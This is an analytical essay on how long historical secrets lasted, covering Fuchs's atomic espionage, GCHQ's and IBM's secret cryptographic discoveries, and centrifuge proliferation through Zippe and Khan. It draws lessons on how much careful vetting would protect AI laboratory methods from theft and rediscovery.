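A Soviet file dates Klaus Fuchs's recruitment to August 1941, so he was already a spy when he reached Los Alamos. A check before he entered could therefore have found evidence of spying, which was probably not true of Linwei Ding at Google. The case is weak evidence against careful vetting. It is better evidence that vetting becomes less careful when a project is urgent and the candidate is hard to replace, and an AI laboratory in a close race would face the same temptation to relax its checks. Britain responded to the scandal with more intrusive checks on atomic staff, known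 as positive vetting.

According to The National Archives, the later investigation of Fuchs produced no evidence of spying, and he went to prison in 1950 only because he confessed.

Restricting access did not stop Fuchs either. The chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission said in a November 1950 interview that only about 150 people in the country would know how to make the bomb, and that Fuchs knew all about it (*Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*). Compartments can keep a secret from thousands of other employees, but they do little against a spy who has access to it.

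### How much time the spies saved

Moscow had known about the bomb for years by then. In *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018), the historian explains that another spy, John Cairncross, passed on a British report that judged a bomb feasible. It reached Moscow in October 1941, but nobody acted on it for about a year. The German army was approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran Soviet intelligence, suspected a trap.

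The Soviet Union worked out some of the bomb's physics without spies. In 1941 the Soviet physicists Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton calculated that a bomb would need about ten kilograms of uranium. They built on a paper that Peierls had published in a scientific journal in 1940. Peierls and a colleague used the same paper in the secret memorandum that prompted Britain's research.

One of the most useful things the spies supplied was short enough for Fuchs to have explained in a sentence. In spring 1944 Los Alamos discovered that plutonium made in reactors emits too many stray neutrons for a simple gun-type bomb, which would fizzle. That left implosion, a harder method in which explosives squeeze the plutonium from all sides. Soviet scientists had no plutonium to measure, so the finding was new to them.

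The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Without espionage, it could have done so by 1951 or 1952, according to estimates in Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an account of Holloway's research. Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017) reports that the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov thought the spies had saved one or two years at most. The chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission also said they had saved one to two years. American analysts, who did not yet know about Fuchs, had predicted in 1946 that a Soviet bomb would enter production between 1950 and 1953, according to the CIA.

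These estimates are close to one another and allow a rough calculation. The American monopoly lasted 4.1 years from the first test. If spying saved the Soviet Union between one and three years, the monopoly would otherwise have lasted between 5.1 and 7.1 years. In the leakage model, theft would then account for 20% to 42% of the leak rate, and even perfect vetting could have removed no more than that. A single case cannot establish a rate, and the estimates are informed guesses.

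They may also overstate the spies' contribution, because the Soviet project was short of uranium as well as knowledge. In 1945 Khariton helped find about 100 tons of uranium oxide in Germany, which the project's scientific head, Igor Kurchatov, estimated saved a year on the first reactor. By 1951 the project employed over 600,000 people, many of them miners. The Soviets still had to produce plutonium for the stolen design, much as someone who stole an AI training recipe would still need chips.

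The United States itself gave away some of the most important information. Before August 1945 the Soviet project was a small laboratory effort. Stalin made it a top priority two weeks after Hiroshima, since everyone now knew a bomb worked. Within days of the bombings the US government published the Smyth Report, an official history that described the physics and the production of bomb material in general terms but left out most of the weapon design. By 1946 a high-school physics teacher had reportedly used it to calculate the size of a bomb. MacKenzie thinks the report and Fuchs's data together gave Soviet scientists the confidence to try fewer approaches at once.

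The hydrogen bomb case comes closer to a controlled comparison. In 1948 Fuchs passed on American ideas for such a weapon, and the Soviet Union set up two groups to study the problem. Only Zeldovich's group saw the stolen material. Andrei Sakharov, in the other group, thought of a different design, and the Soviet Union tested his design first, in August 1953.

Soviet scientists then found the more powerful two-stage design and tested it in November 1955, three years after the first American test of one. Holloway believes they found it independently. Kurchatov and others told Soviet leaders that month that they did not know whether the Americans had the same idea, but that the size of the American explosions made them think so. The United States could not test its design without showing rivals that something of the kind was possible, and the same was true of OpenAI when it released o1.

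### Why a diagram was not enough

MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argue in a chapter of *Knowing Machines* that documents alone could not transfer the ability to build a bomb, because much of that ability was tacit knowledge. The comparison below uses the dates they collected.

| Country | Start of project | First test | Years | Help from an earlier programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | None |
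| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Fuchs's diagram and description |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | More than 20 people who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | None known on design |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | 9 | Shredded but legible Soviet notes on implosion |

The Soviet Union and Britain both set out to copy the Nagasaki bomb, and both took longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain's delay is more surprising because it had scientists who had worked at Los Alamos as well as the design. They wrote a manual from memory, hoping to avoid repeating the work, but each had seen only part of the laboratory, and none knew how to make a crucible that could hold molten plutonium without reacting with it. The explosive castings shrank unevenly, and the team filled the gaps with adhesive tape. British planners had expected in 1944 to need fewer than 400 staff for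 all their atomic research, but by 1952 they had over 5,000, with more than 1,000 working on weapons.

A company that poaches a few engineers may similarly gain less than it hoped if the skill is spread across a whole organisation. A spy would then be less useful to it too.

Pakistan's experience supports the same conclusion. US officials believed that China had given Pakistan a complete, tested bomb design, but Pakistan took several years to master implosion. Cleared staff at Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, could read everything Los Alamos had written. Their first two bombs, in 1953, were embarrassing failures, though partly because they had chosen a new design instead of copying a proven one.

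The delays have other explanations. The programme times include the years needed to produce plutonium or enriched uranium, so nobody can tell how long design alone would have taken. MacKenzie acknowledges this, and also that the national programmes' first tests all seem to have succeeded, which counts against a strong version of the argument. In the Soviet case, secrecy wasted time. Kurchatov could not tell most of his colleagues about the stolen documents, so he suggested promising ideas at meetings and let them repeat the research.

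Designing a bomb on paper is much easier than building one. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes an American experiment in the 1960s in which three young physicists with no weapons experience produced a design using only unclassified sources. Skills can also become easier to obtain over time, when a machine or computer program that anyone can buy replaces work that once needed an expert. MacKenzie calls this "black boxing".

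A thief who copies an AI company's code can run it without fully understanding how it works, whereas the Soviet Union got a bomb design from Fuchs and still had to build an industry to make the bomb. Tacit knowledge therefore probably protects AI methods less than it protected the bomb, at least against someone who takes the whole codebase and has enough suitable chips.

### Two discoveries in cryptography

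A cryptographic method is the closest historical match to an AI algorithm, because neither needs a factory. Until the 1970s, people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. In 1969, James Ellis of the British intelligence agency GCHQ realised that a shared key might be unnecessary if only the receiver held a secret. He wrote up the idea in January 1970 but had no practical way to do it, as *Non-secret encryption* explains.

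Cocks (1973) supplied one that November in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*. The receiver picks two prime numbers, P and Q, and sends out only their product, N = P × Q. Anyone can use N to scramble a message, but unscrambling it is practical only for someone who knows P and Q. The primes are easy to find when N is small, such as 33 = 3 × 11, but an ordinary computer takes far too long to find them when N has hundreds of digits. In 1974 a third GCHQ employee, Malcolm Williamson, found a way for two people to agree on a shared key over an open line.

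Researchers outside government knew nothing of this. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea and a method like Williamson's in 1976, and a group at MIT found an equivalent of Cocks's method, now called RSA, in 1977. GCHQ did not disclose its work until 1997, according to the US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie*.

The second discovery took outsiders much longer. Around 1974 a team at IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that protected bank transactions and much else. Coppersmith (1994) revealed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that the team already knew a powerful way of breaking ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis.

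The attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studies how the difference changes. The cipher mixes each message with a secret key by an operation written ⊕, which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. If a and b are two message bits and k is a key bit, then

(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

so the unknown key cancels out. The cipher then passes the bits through substitution tables, and each table turns a given difference into some results more often than others. An attacker who can follow a likely pattern through the whole cipher can work backwards to the key. IBM chose tables in which no pattern would survive more than one time in four. An attacker who needs a pattern to survive ten tables would therefore succeed at most about once in a million tries.

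IBM published the cipher but not the reasons for its design. After discussions with America's National Security Agency (NSA), it decided that publishing them would reveal the attack, which was useful against many other ciphers. Coppersmith names ten developers, including himself, and mentions several consultants. He had an interest in defending the design, since critics suspected that the secrecy hid a deliberate weakness. But the outsiders' results support his account. Biham and Shamir (1990), in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, could break a shortened version of DES in minutes on a personal computer, but the full version was far harder to break.

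Some of the ideas behind the attack appeared in work by Bert den Boer in 1988, and Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, shortly before Biham and Shamir's papers. After some 14 years without published progress, several researchers had come close to the attack within two years. A new Japanese cipher, FEAL, seems to have prompted this. Den Boer and Murphy both attacked it, and Biham and Shamir say in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* that it motivated the first version of their attack.

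| Discovery | Known in secret | Published by outsiders | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key encryption | January 1970 | 1976 | 6 years |
| Method based on two primes | November 1973 | 1977 | 4 years |
| Agreeing on a key over an open line | 1974 | 1976 | 2 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | By 1974 | 1990 | 16 years |

As far as anyone knows, GCHQ's staff stayed silent about these methods for more than two decades, but their silence kept the methods secret for only a few years. Better vetting could not have kept them secret for longer, because the outsiders who developed the same methods took nothing from the agency.

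A theft could still have mattered if one had occurred, and it would have mattered more for the discovery that took longer to repeat. Suppose spies would obtain either kind of method once in ten years on average, a rate of 1/120 per month. If rediscovery takes two years on average, theft makes up 17% of the leak rate, and perfect vetting extends the secret's expected life from 20 months to 24. If rediscovery takes 16 years, theft makes up 62%, and perfect vetting extends the expected life from about six years to 16.

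### The gas centrifuge

Wood, Glaser and Kemp write in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (2008) that making the nuclear material is the hardest part of building a nuclear weapon. Natural uranium contains very little uranium-235, the lighter form that a uranium bomb needs. A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier form drifts outwards, which leaves the gas nearer the middle slightly richer in uranium-235. Kemp explains in *Gas Centrifuge Theory and Development* (2009) that the United States led in centrifuge technology at first but dropped it during the Manhattan Project.

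The Soviet Union then solved the main technical problems with the gas centrifuge with the help of prisoners of war, including the Austrian engineer Gernot Zippe. It released him in the summer of 1956. According to Wood and colleagues, American intelligence agents soon found him and eventually persuaded him to repeat his Soviet work at the University of Virginia. His machine led to new centrifuges in the United States and at Urenco, a joint enterprise of Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany.

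Vetting could not have prevented this. The Soviet authorities knew that Zippe was a foreigner who owed them no loyalty, and they let him leave with years of experience. The Americans were collecting information, but for Zippe it was close to an ordinary job move.

The next transfer was a theft by A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who worked for a Dutch contractor to Urenco in the early 1970s and took centrifuge designs back to Pakistan. Wood and colleagues trace the technology's later spread from Pakistan to Libya, Iran and North Korea. Stopping Khan would have been very valuable, because this one employee helped several governments that Urenco's owners would never have supplied.

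Other countries developed centrifuges largely on their own. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that Kemp examined 21 programmes and concluded that 14 countries had succeeded with minimal technical and human resources. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) quotes Kemp comparing the wartime enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, which employed about 12,000 people, with a centrifuge plant that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) argues that nearly all states could now build the basic 1960s centrifuge without foreign help. The technology has stayed much the same while countries' engineering skills have improved.

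If Kemp is right, stopping Khan would only have delayed Pakistan. The Atomic Energy Commission was less confident in its early studies that such countries could manage alone, according to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk*. It estimated that non-industrial countries such as Cuba or Egypt would take about eight years, need help from a more advanced country, and struggle to keep a plant completely secret.

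American officials were tightening controls on the gas centrifuge around 1960, but feared this would be pointless if Dutch or West German researchers worked openly, according to the National Security Archive. AI laboratories face the same problem today when a competitor publishes a method they have kept secret.

Practical skill still mattered to some buyers. In the late 1980s a German firm, H+H, agreed to supply Iraq with about 50 centrifuge rotors. It had the specifications but could not make cylinders that met them, which delayed Iraq's programme. *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks*, from exportcontrols.info, describes how the firm then heard from Walter Busse, a rotor expert and former employee of a legitimate contractor, who had once managed centrifuge manufacturing for Urenco.

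### What made secrets last

The number of people who knew a secret mattered less than one might expect, because keeping the group small reduces the risk of theft and gossip but does not slow outsiders who are working on the same problem independently. Roughly ten people at IBM and an unknown number at the NSA kept differential cryptanalysis quiet for 16 years. A similarly small group knew about GCHQ's public-key work, but outsiders had discovered all of it themselves by 1977.

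They were slow mainly because few people were looking. Hardly anyone outside government studied ciphers seriously in the early 1970s. By the late 1980s a research community had formed and had new ciphers to attack, and it soon discovered the IBM secret. Having several teams search can greatly shorten the wait. If one team would need 16 years on average to find a method, the first of 20 equally good teams searching independently would find it in just under ten months on average.

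A secret was also easier to keep if using it revealed nothing. The bombing of Hiroshima revealed that the atomic bomb existed. IBM's knowledge was visible only in a cipher that resisted an attack outsiders had not yet discovered, although researchers worked out some of the design rules from the published tables. The closest AI equivalent is a method that makes training cheaper without changing how the model behaves.

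The need for tacit skill gave some protection even after the bomb design reached the Soviets, because a rival with the diagram still had years of work to do. Cocks's method had no such protection, since a competent mathematician could use it after reading a short note.

### How far the comparison goes

These three famous cases are not a representative sample of secrets. The GCHQ and IBM discoveries became public only after outsiders had found the same things. An agency has no reason to mention a method that nobody has rediscovered, so the known cases make rediscovery look faster than it is. Successful thefts are also missing from the record. If a foreign service had stolen GCHQ's papers in 1974, it would have kept quiet, and the delays in the table would be the same.

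We also cannot separate the effect of vetting from that of the rest of the clearance regime in these cases. GCHQ's employees were vetted, but they also worked under laws that punished disclosure and, unlike AI researchers, had hardly any competitors to join.

The largest difference from 1970s cryptography is that thousands of researchers at rival AI laboratories now work on the same problems. They can also test many ideas in days. Several laboratories built reasoning models within months of o1, while the quickest rediscovery in the cryptography table took about two years. The 1970s record therefore probably overstates how useful vetting would be now for methods that many rivals are seeking. It may be a better guide to methods that need unusually large experiments, because few laboratories can afford to run them.
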